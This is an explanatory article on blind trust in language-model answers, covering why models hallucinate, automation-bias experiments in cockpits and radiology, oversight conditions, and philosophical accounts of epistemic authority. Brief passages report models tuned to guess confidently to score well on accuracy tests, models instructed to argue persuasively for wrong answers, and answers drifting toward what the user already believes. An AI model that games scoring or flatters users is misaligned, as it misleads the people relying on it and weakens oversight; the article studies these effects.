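# Blind trust in language-model outputs and the loss of effective human oversight

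## Language-model predictions, human oversight and automation bias

Blind trust in a language model means acting on its output without checking it against anything else. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. Their answers are right often enough to be useful, but the errors are frequent enough to do damage. The usual safeguard, from hospitals to software firms, is a person who reviews the output before anyone uses it, and it fails when that person stops looking. Often the reviewer is the user, working alone, and nobody else will see a mistake in time.

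In the 1990s, psychologists described a similar failure among users of cockpit computers and called it automation bias. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from their work, though they studied machines far simpler than language models.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, including the user's question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

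Those probabilities come from two stages of training, which Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain for working biologists in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of existing text. In fine-tuning, they use human feedback to shift it toward helpful replies that follow instructions. The model's output is a prediction of how the preceding text is likely to continue, but a user may read it as a statement of fact, a judgement or an instruction.

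When a language model predicts text, it does not look anything up. If asked for a reference, it produces text formatted like one, with authors, a year and a journal, whether or not the article exists. Sharpton and colleagues stress that invented citations read as fluently as genuine ones because the same mechanism produces both. Researchers call confident, plausible but false output "hallucination".

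Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that removing errors from the training text would not stop language models from making false statements. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that can learn from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs but cannot work out a pet's date of birth, however many photographs it is given.

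The proof turns any language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones. The classifier counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Run the classifier on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and call its rate of mistakes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

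$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data. Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small. For birthdays the fraction is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When facts have no pattern, the classifier does badly, so the model must often generate falsehoods.

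In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate is roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem covers models before fine-tuning. Later training removes many of these errors but not all, partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them will answer every question. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Yet o4-mini scored higher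 on accuracy, the figure usually reported, by 24% to 22%. Many of the questions concern obscure facts, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday error rates, but they show that ranking models by accuracy can favour the less trustworthy one.

Nothing in a wrong answer shows the reader that it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund supposedly listed in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The disagreement would have made anyone who saw all three answers suspicious, but a user normally sees only one.

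Most chatbots can now search the web and run code, which helps, but a model can still misread a page it has retrieved. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that such tools move the checking problem elsewhere without solving it. OpenAI points out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can return "I don't know". Until models do so reliably, somebody has to check their outputs.

### What makes human oversight effective

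Human oversight refers to the arrangements that let a person monitor, validate, correct or stop what an automated system does. Lawmakers rely on it heavily, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Responsibility for overseeing chatbots has fallen mostly to users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that chatbot companies display a notice that the system can make mistakes and advise users to check anything important. The person who wants the answer must therefore also supervise the system, and may have little time or training to do so.

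Human oversight is effective when the person can detect an error, has the power to stop it, and does both often enough to reduce harm. Assigning a person to the role does not ensure this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the aim of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions the person must meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

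An invented case shows how each can fail. A language model drafts replies to patients who write to a pharmacy about their medicines. A pharmacist, who is at her desk all day, must approve every reply before it goes out.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The pharmacist lacks it if the software sends each reply after ten seconds whatever she clicks. Sterz and colleagues call a button of this sort a "pseudo-option".
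- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including knowledge of what to do about a risk. She lacks it if she sees the draft but not the patient's other prescriptions, so that a dangerous combination looks like sound advice.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention. She lacks it at the end of a double shift, when her eyes pass over the text and her mind is somewhere else.
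- Fitting intentions means wanting to do what the role is for. She lacks them if her bonus depends on the number of replies approved and she has come to care mainly about the queue.

In every version the pharmacy could truthfully state that a pharmacist approved the reply.

Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On their account, a reviewer who could not have known about the dangerous combination is not responsible for letting it through, even if she signed the approval. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. The four conditions help to diagnose why a reviewer failed, but it takes experiments to find out how many errors a reviewer who roughly meets them will catch.

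Sterz and colleagues list automation bias among the things that undermine oversight, and they connect it with every condition for effective oversight except causal power. The person can still stop the system, but they know less about the situation, have less control over their attention and, over time, become less willing to do the job.

### Automation bias and the flight-simulator experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own. The idea goes back to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automated cockpits with NASA in the 1990s. In their early work, they described people using the computer's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot, for example, might take a mental short cut by reading the computer's message instead of the instruments.

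In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that follow from automation bias. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the system, as when someone pastes a model's invented reference into an article. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when someone asks a model to list the risky clauses in a contract and misses one the model left out.

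People also overlook things when they work without a computer, so omission errors may not be caused by automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that was designed to settle this question. Eighty undergraduates each used a simple simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events required a response.

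Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid was not always accurate but that the gauges and the map were. The aid failed to give a prompt on six events and gave a directive that contradicted the instruments on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so ordinary inattention cannot account for the gap. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it in an average of 3.92 cases out of six (about 65%), even though a correct reading was on the same screen throughout. Nearly a quarter of them followed the wrong directive all six times.

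The aid still improved performance overall. On average, students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. A manager who looked only at the totals would install the aid, perhaps rightly, without seeing that its users failed to catch slightly more than half of its twelve errors.

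The participants were students in a laboratory, with no real passengers at risk. Skitka obtained a similar result in a second experiment with 144 students, who followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives. Working with a partner made no difference. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which professional pilots did no better. When a display falsely warned of an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire.

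Skitka offered several explanations in an interview with the magazine. People choose whatever takes the least effort. They work less hard when they share a task, and the partner can be a computer. They also tend to treat computers as authorities. Aviation Today raised another possibility, that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own understanding before he doubts the machine. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may be true.

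### Complacency, trust and reliance

In this literature, complacency means watching an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. A pharmacist who has stopped reading a language model's drafts is complacent. Automation bias means giving too much weight to the system's suggestion, as when a pharmacist notices that the dose in a draft contradicts her reference book and approves it anyway. The two overlap in omission errors, where a person does not check because the system gave no warning.

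In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

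*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a psychological state of being willing to make oneself vulnerable to another, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust contributes to the intention to rely, but people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a lawyer with a deadline in an hour may use a citation she has little confidence in.

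The simulator data fit this distinction well. The aid correctly announced 94% of events. The students who used it estimated about 81%, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. The pilots who shut down the engine wrote afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a survey of attitudes, both groups would have appeared healthily sceptical. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges did make more errors, so attitudes are relevant, but measuring them is a weak substitute for observing what people do.

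Overreliance is the behavior of accepting wrong outputs or delegating decisions to a system more than its reliability warrants. The opposite is underreliance, which is rejecting good advice out of distrust or overconfidence. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which people cannot achieve just by being more suspicious.

### From answer to harm

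With language models, the failure usually follows the same steps. The model gives a fluent, complete answer, and the user believes it on the model's word without weighing the evidence anew. The user then doesn't check the answer against anything outside it, such as by opening the cited case, running the code or asking a colleague who knows. Rereading the answer, however carefully, doesn't count as a check. Next, the user acts on the answer by filing the brief, taking the dose or deploying the program. If the answer was wrong and nobody further along catches it, harm follows.

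## How unchecked trust in a language model differs from automation bias in decision support

Decision support software gives a professional a recommendation, such as a risk score or a category, and leaves the decision to them. Most research on automation bias is about such software, and its findings apply to chatbot users only as far as the two situations are alike. The best-known case for comparison comes from breast screening.

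### Radiologists and a mistaken aid

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that describes what a breast image shows and helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

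| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images. Its members averaged over 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

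The danger in a real clinic is smaller than these figures suggest. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than twelve in 40, and that no patient depended on the study's readings. The study also had no unaided readings for comparison, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the twelve images anyway.

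In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of them false. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false AI findings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, but with so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

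Sánchez still considers the mammography experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among the studies he reviewed. The experiment cannot establish whether an aid makes screening better or worse overall. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure how radiologists responded to wrong suggestions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the experiment.

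### Evidence in the user's hands

In both the mammogram experiment and Skitka's simulator experiment, every participant had evidence that contradicted the machine's errors. Radiologists who doubted a suggested category could look at the mammogram again, and the students in the simulator had accurate gauges in front of them throughout.

Chatbot users often have no other evidence to check an answer against. A tenant might ask a chatbot how long her landlord may hold on to her deposit. She asks because she doesn't know, and nothing on her screen contradicts a wrong answer. If she acts on it, she has failed to look for evidence rather than discounted evidence she already had. To check the answer, she would have to find the law and understand it.

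A person's own knowledge can partly substitute for evidence on the screen. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. Participants answered, rated their confidence and then discussed some of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

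In an exploratory analysis of all four experiments, a language model could win over people who were 50% confident in their first answer to a falsehood almost as easily as to the truth, with a difference of about one percentage point. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. The tenant, who has no view of her own, is closer to the people who were 50% confident.

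This contrast depends more on the task than on the technology. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract can check the summary against the contract, and a programmer can run the code. Both are in much the same position as the radiologist, and if they accept an answer that the contract or the test run contradicts, their mistake is automation bias.

### Answers that are partly right

Researchers can mark a BI-RADS category right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that earlier research on overreliance mostly dealt with fields that have clear standards like this. A chatbot's answer may be a page long and contain dozens of claims, only some of them true.

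Sánchez cites an evaluation in which clinical experts rated descriptions that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had written of 184 diseases. They judged 56.0% good enough to teach from, 28.3% "partially deficient" and 15.8% inadequate. The mammography experiment had no equivalent of the partially deficient group. A student who rejects one of these descriptions to avoid learning something false also loses much that is true.

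An answer can also reach the right conclusion but contain a factual error. Jones and colleagues asked, for example, whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. When GPT-5 argued for the correct answer, it repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving 0.15 mm when the true figure is about 0.04 mm. A participant who agreed with GPT-5 would score a point but come away with a false number.

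Overreliance is harder to measure with a language model than with a decision-support system. The override rate, the share of cases in which a person rejects the system's answer, works only when each case has a single answer to accept or reject. Someone who corrects a date in a chatbot's report but keeps an invented citation has both overridden the model and relied on it too much. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, also have no agreed standard for judging the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance is harder to detect in such cases and may matter more.

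### Reliability on one task and on many

Because a diagnostic aid does one job, researchers can measure its accuracy, and a hospital can give its radiologists the results. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms.

Hospitals sometimes adopt even narrow decision-support tools before anyone has tested them independently. Hundreds of American hospitals did so with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians couldn't notice this overall pattern because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

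A single error rate would be of little use for a general-purpose language model. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can be dependable on capital cities and very unreliable on birthdays. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a broader version of the problem, which researchers call the "jagged frontier": AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. Users therefore cannot safely infer that a model that solves a difficult problem will manage a simple one, as they reasonably could with a colleague.

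Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to an AI tool's errors by showing 577 American adults its attempts at ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

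The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because they make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People responded to the number of errors, but there was no clear sign that it mattered which diagrams the errors were on. Participants had also seen all ten results and a summary, which is far more information than most chatbot users have.

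Without feedback, people may learn little about a model's reliability. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had four conversations with a model that was always right or always wrong, but weren't told which answers were correct. When the model disagreed with them in the fifth conversation, the one that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. Participants relied less on the inaccurate model when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A radiologist may eventually see a biopsy result, but many chatbot users never find out whether an answer was right.

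### Customer and overseer

A hospital radiologist is employed and trained to judge images, and she knows that catching errors is part of her job. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram.

Nobody appoints a chatbot user to oversee the system. A tenant who asks one for help with a letter may not realise that she is also the only person supervising it. She may lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions simply because she wants to get her letter written. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, ask users to approve their actions, further "blurring the line between user and overseer".

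Some remedies for automation bias assume that the user has a formal role. Dratsch told RSNA that it can help to make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. A hospital can do that with its staff, but a private user, such as a tenant, has no employer or regulator to answer to. But the tenant loses her own money if the answer is wrong, which may make her more careful than someone who reviews other people's drafts all day. People who use chatbots at work fall somewhere in between. A lawyer has professional duties whichever tool she uses, but her firm may never have told her that they include reviewing a model's output.

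### Advice that comes with its own reasons

The radiologists saw little more than a category, although the interface could also show a heatmap over the image. A language model can supply an argument for its answer, with figures, citations and replies to objections. A user with no other evidence will judge the answer by that argument, but the same model produced both, and whatever caused a wrong answer may also have caused wrong reasons.

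He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared how people respond to the same kind of advice with increasing amounts of explanation. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Other groups could explore the reasons for it through a dashboard of charts, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot running on GPT-4.

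When participants began with the right answer and the system gave the wrong one, those who saw only the advice kept their own answer 57% of the time on average. The figure was 29% with the dashboard, 23% with the basic scripted chatbot and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. Participants in the GPT-4 group were not rushing, since they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the advice. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, partly because explanations also made people more willing to accept good advice.

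He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. The largest drop came with the dashboard, which involved no conversation, so a system's reasons can mislead people even without a chatbot. The GPT-4 chatbot seems to have made matters worse, but the researchers added that group later, outside their preregistered plan, so the finding needs to be replicated.

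*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in people who used a language model to answer questions. When the model was wrong, participants were most accurate if its response included sources but no explanation. Sources let readers check an answer elsewhere, but participants who had them still agreed with 68.2% of the wrong answers.

### Whether this is a new phenomenon

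Chatbot users and radiologists could differ in all these ways and still make the same psychological mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this view, under the heading "Automation bias persists with new AI tools". It attributes much of the bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts, and cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. Skitka explained her participants' behaviour in much the same way about 25 years earlier.

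Other evidence points in the same direction. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people defer to any confident adviser, overreliance on language models need not be a new kind of bias. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 AI incidents reported between 2015 and 2025. The number involving overreliance grew as AI spread, but overreliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents throughout the decade, including the years before ChatGPT, which make up most of the period. The incident data are weak support because they depend on which incidents people choose to report.

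Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, make the best-known argument for a new phenomenon. They call it "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a defined task, such as a sum, but still makes the judgement. In cognitive surrender, they argue, the person no longer works out an answer at all. They present their theory as extending automation bias to include how people decide, from moment to moment, whether to trust the AI or override it.

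Shaw and Nave's behavioural sign of surrender is accuracy that rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong. But the accuracy of the radiologists and Skitka's students also depended on whether the suggestion was right, so researchers cannot use this pattern alone to distinguish surrender from automation bias. They would need to show that people had formed no judgement of their own, which people's final answers do not reveal.

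Sánchez considers the more modest possibility that generative models make automation bias more likely because their fluent language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. He calls the concern plausible but "not tested directly in the studies identified". His review was selective and covered only clinicians' diagnostic work, including a trial of physicians using GPT-4, so it left out experiments with the general public.

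The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Some participants discussed each question with a language model, while others saw only a one-line message stating "the correct answer". On the final question, participants had initially answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advice was always wrong. It persuaded 42% of those who had a conversation and 17% of those who saw only the message.

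Conversation made wrong advice much more persuasive. The experiment also tested whether people learned differently about advisers that conversed and advisers that sent bare messages. Among participants who received feedback, those in conversation agreed 67% of the time with an adviser that had always been right and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. For bare messages, the figures were 25% and 6%. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how much the adviser's record mattered. They consider this consistent with the simple explanation that people learn how often a signal is right and treat a talking adviser like any other signal.

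That would favour the older theory, but the result is less decisive than it looks. Each group had only about 50 people. A good record raised agreement by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 in a bare message, but the main test used odds, and a good record multiplied the odds of agreement by roughly eight in conversation and five in a bare message.

The fourth experiment further complicates the simple explanation, because language models benefited from a good record while human advisers with equally good records did not. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, so these were not ordinary mistakes.

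### An experiment that would decide it

Neither He and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues compared a specialised aid with a general chatbot on the same task. An experiment could do this by asking pharmacists to judge whether prescribed doses are safe, giving them all the same recommendations, some of which are wrong. Half would see only the verdict, from a dosing tool with a published error rate. The other half would see the same verdict and error rate in a chatbot's answer that also explains the verdict.

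Within each half, the researchers would randomly vary whether the patient's record was already on the screen or took some effort to find, and whether the pharmacist was a named reviewer or was asking for her own purposes. One additional group would work without any aid, providing the baseline that the mammography experiment lacked. Another would read the chatbot's text under the dosing tool's name, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the chatbot's reputation. The researchers would record each pharmacist's decision and whether she consulted the patient's record before accepting a verdict.

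If unchecked trust in a chatbot is ordinary automation bias, chatbot users and users of decision-support tools should make about the same number of errors when they have the same evidence, role and knowledge of the error rate. If chatbot users consult the evidence less often even when it is in front of them, the chatbot is changing whether people check, as Shaw and Nave's theory would suggest. If they consult it just as often but still accept more wrong answers, the harm would come from persuasion, and getting people to look at the evidence would not be enough to prevent it.

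## Why users treat a model's answer as authoritative

When a tenant accepts a chatbot's answer about her deposit without looking up the law, she treats the chatbot much as she would treat a lawyer. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for people who take its word as a reason to believe something without weighing the evidence themselves. They disagree about when this is rational, and their arguments help settle what a language model would need to deserve such treatment. Experimenters have instead studied which features of an answer lead people to treat it as authoritative, whether or not it deserves to be.

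### Being an authority and seeming to be one

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes authority in this sense as relative to a particular person, subject and time. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe even if she knows no more about it than her neighbours do. But an authority has to be substantially more reliable than the other person, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

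Under a purely subjective definition, a source is an authority for anyone who believes it is much better placed to know the truth than they are, so chatbots are already authorities for many of their users. Jäger prefers definitions that also require the belief to be true. A chatbot that is usually right about tenancy law could meet that requirement too, but a tenant using it would have trouble finding out whether it does.

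Some philosophers argue that telling people something is more than giving them evidence. The speaker in effect says "Take my word for it!", which relieves listeners of the need to check and lets them refer any challenge back to the speaker. This idea is controversial even for human speakers. Chatbots produce sentences in the same form, so users read what looks like a guarantee. Only the company that runs the chatbot could honour that guarantee, and it declines to by posting a notice that advises users to check anything important.

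### Pre-emption

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of political authority that others have since applied to belief. The usual test of authority is his "normal justification thesis", which *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes from his book *The Morality of Freedom*. Under this thesis, people should accept someone's directives as binding if they are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following the directives than by deciding for themselves. A directive that passes the test replaces their own reasons. For example, passengers who accept a captain's orders in a storm do not weigh each order against their own ideas about seamanship.

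In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applies this structure to belief. She argues that I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing what they believe is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. On this "pre-emption view", their belief then "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p".

The main argument for deferring to an expert is based on track records. Suppose a tenant would answer 70% of yes-or-no questions about tenancy law correctly on her own, a lawyer would answer 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 34, and the lawyer will be right on 27 of those. If the tenant can't tell which seven she has right, sometimes following her own judgement instead of the lawyer's may feel prudent, but it will leave her below the 90% she would get by always deferring.

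This argument does not require the authority to have a mind. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of the book, explains that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. Believing something because somebody said so requires more, because the listener has to trust the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy. Zagzebski defends that trust by analogy, arguing that I tell the truth unless I have some special reason not to, and that other people are basically like me. The analogy does not apply to a language model, whose sentences come from training to predict text and to give replies that people rate as helpful. Treating a model as an authority would have to be justified by its record, as it is for a thermometer.

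A language model answers questions on many subjects, unlike a thermometer, which does one job. Before deferring to a model, a tenant would need to know how accurate it has been on tenancy law, preferably in her own country. Its answer may also shift towards what she already appears to believe, whereas a thermometer's reading does not depend on what its owner hopes to see.

### An answer as one piece of evidence

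The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects pre-emption, the replacement of one's own reasons with an authority's. She treats an expert's word as one piece of evidence among others, which may be by far the strongest but does not cancel the rest. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she argues against both always pre-empting and always adding an authority's reasons to one's own.

One of her objections, which Jäger discusses, concerns people from irrational communities. A woman who grew up among extremists may sincerely judge that extremists are the likeliest people to give her the truth. If their word replaces her own reasons, she cannot notice that they are wrong. Jäger answers that extremists are not better placed than she is, so on his definition they were never authorities. He admits that this does not help her in practice. A chatbot user is in an uncomfortably similar position, because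 she also has to choose a source before she knows whether it deserves her trust.

Even defenders of pre-emption need some limit. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day should stop treating that doctor as an authority. For less obvious failures, Jäger reports Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that laypeople can test an authority without specialist knowledge by checking whether other authorities disagree, whether the reasoning contradicts itself, and whether the claim conflicts with what is known in other fields. The tenant could do at least some of this by phoning an advice line.

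Lackey's account applies easily to a language model, because a thing can supply evidence without believing anything. It is harder to decide how much weight the model's answer should carry. If the tenant has no other evidence, weighing the answer and deferring to it lead her to the same belief. Moderate critics of pre-emption accept complete deference when the person is clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable. The tenant meets the first condition, but she does not know how reliable the chatbot is.

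Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tries to turn the evidence view into a rule for users. They should defer by default to an AI system that has demonstrated its superiority in a domain, and hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
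- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider, such as an unusual clause in her lease.

Lange concludes that few current systems warrant even this conditional deference. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question odd results. A general-purpose chatbot does not easily meet the condition about domains, since nobody has tested it on most of the things people ask. His rule is also weak in practice because it makes deference the default, so a user who never looks for the exceptions will behave exactly as if she accepted pre-emption.

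### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Raz, Zagzebski and Lackey all describe people who deliberate about a source. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes what happens once that deliberation stops. An experienced climber who trusts her rope thinks about the climb without considering whether the rope will hold. A nervous beginner relies on an identical rope just as heavily, but does not yet trust it in this sense.

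On Nguyen's account, trusting a source of information means having an unquestioning attitude toward what it delivers in some domain. A person with this attitude is disposed both to accept each item immediately and to deflect doubts about doing so. One mistake need not end the trust, though strong reasons can overcome this disposition. After a head-on collision with a car that had swerved across the road, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and judged them just as well-meaning, but could no longer put them out of mind.

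Nguyen's concept is narrower than the willingness to be vulnerable that Ibrahim and colleagues call trust, and closer to behaviour. It resembles Shaw and Nave's cognitive surrender, but Nguyen considers it an ordinary and often reasonable way for limited minds to cope with a world with far too much to examine.

A language model can meet Nguyen's conditions for trust because they concern only the person who trusts. The account also explains how somebody can agree that chatbots make mistakes and still accept every answer. Nguyen gives the example of a researcher who studies the failings of human memory, including her own, but never doubts her recollection of breakfast. Doubting a source in general is separate from doubting a particular item from it, and a notice that the system can make mistakes raises only general doubt.

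Whether it is wise to stop questioning a source depends on how the person came to trust it. Climbers learn to trust a rope through many practice falls, and if the rope breaks, the failure is obvious. A chatbot's wrong answer about a rental deposit may cause no visible trouble for months, if it ever does, so a tenant can gradually stop questioning the chatbot even though nothing has tested its reliability.

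### Conversation, formatting and citations

Users respond to how an answer looks and sounds, including how conversational it is. Few work through philosophical conditions before they accept it.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news article, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared set and rated the chatbot's credibility after receiving false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Those who got a highly conversational reply were more likely to find the information credible than those who got a less conversational one, even when it was blatantly wrong.

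Liao and Sundar explain the effect with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack intuition and cannot make subjective judgements. A conversational reply weakens that assumption and removes some useful suspicion. Jones and colleagues had already found that wrong advice persuades more people in a conversation than in a one-line message. Participants in the health experiment submitted only one prompt, so a long argument could not have persuaded them.

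The experiment also tested whether verification tools would help. Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to press a verification button before continuing, some could press one if they wished, and the rest had no tool. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, as nearly half did when it was optional. People who choose to verify may be more sceptical to begin with, which could explain part of the drop in the optional group. The icon result is easier to interpret, and it suggests that the standard notice in a chat window may not reduce trust either, since it also warns users without requiring them to act.

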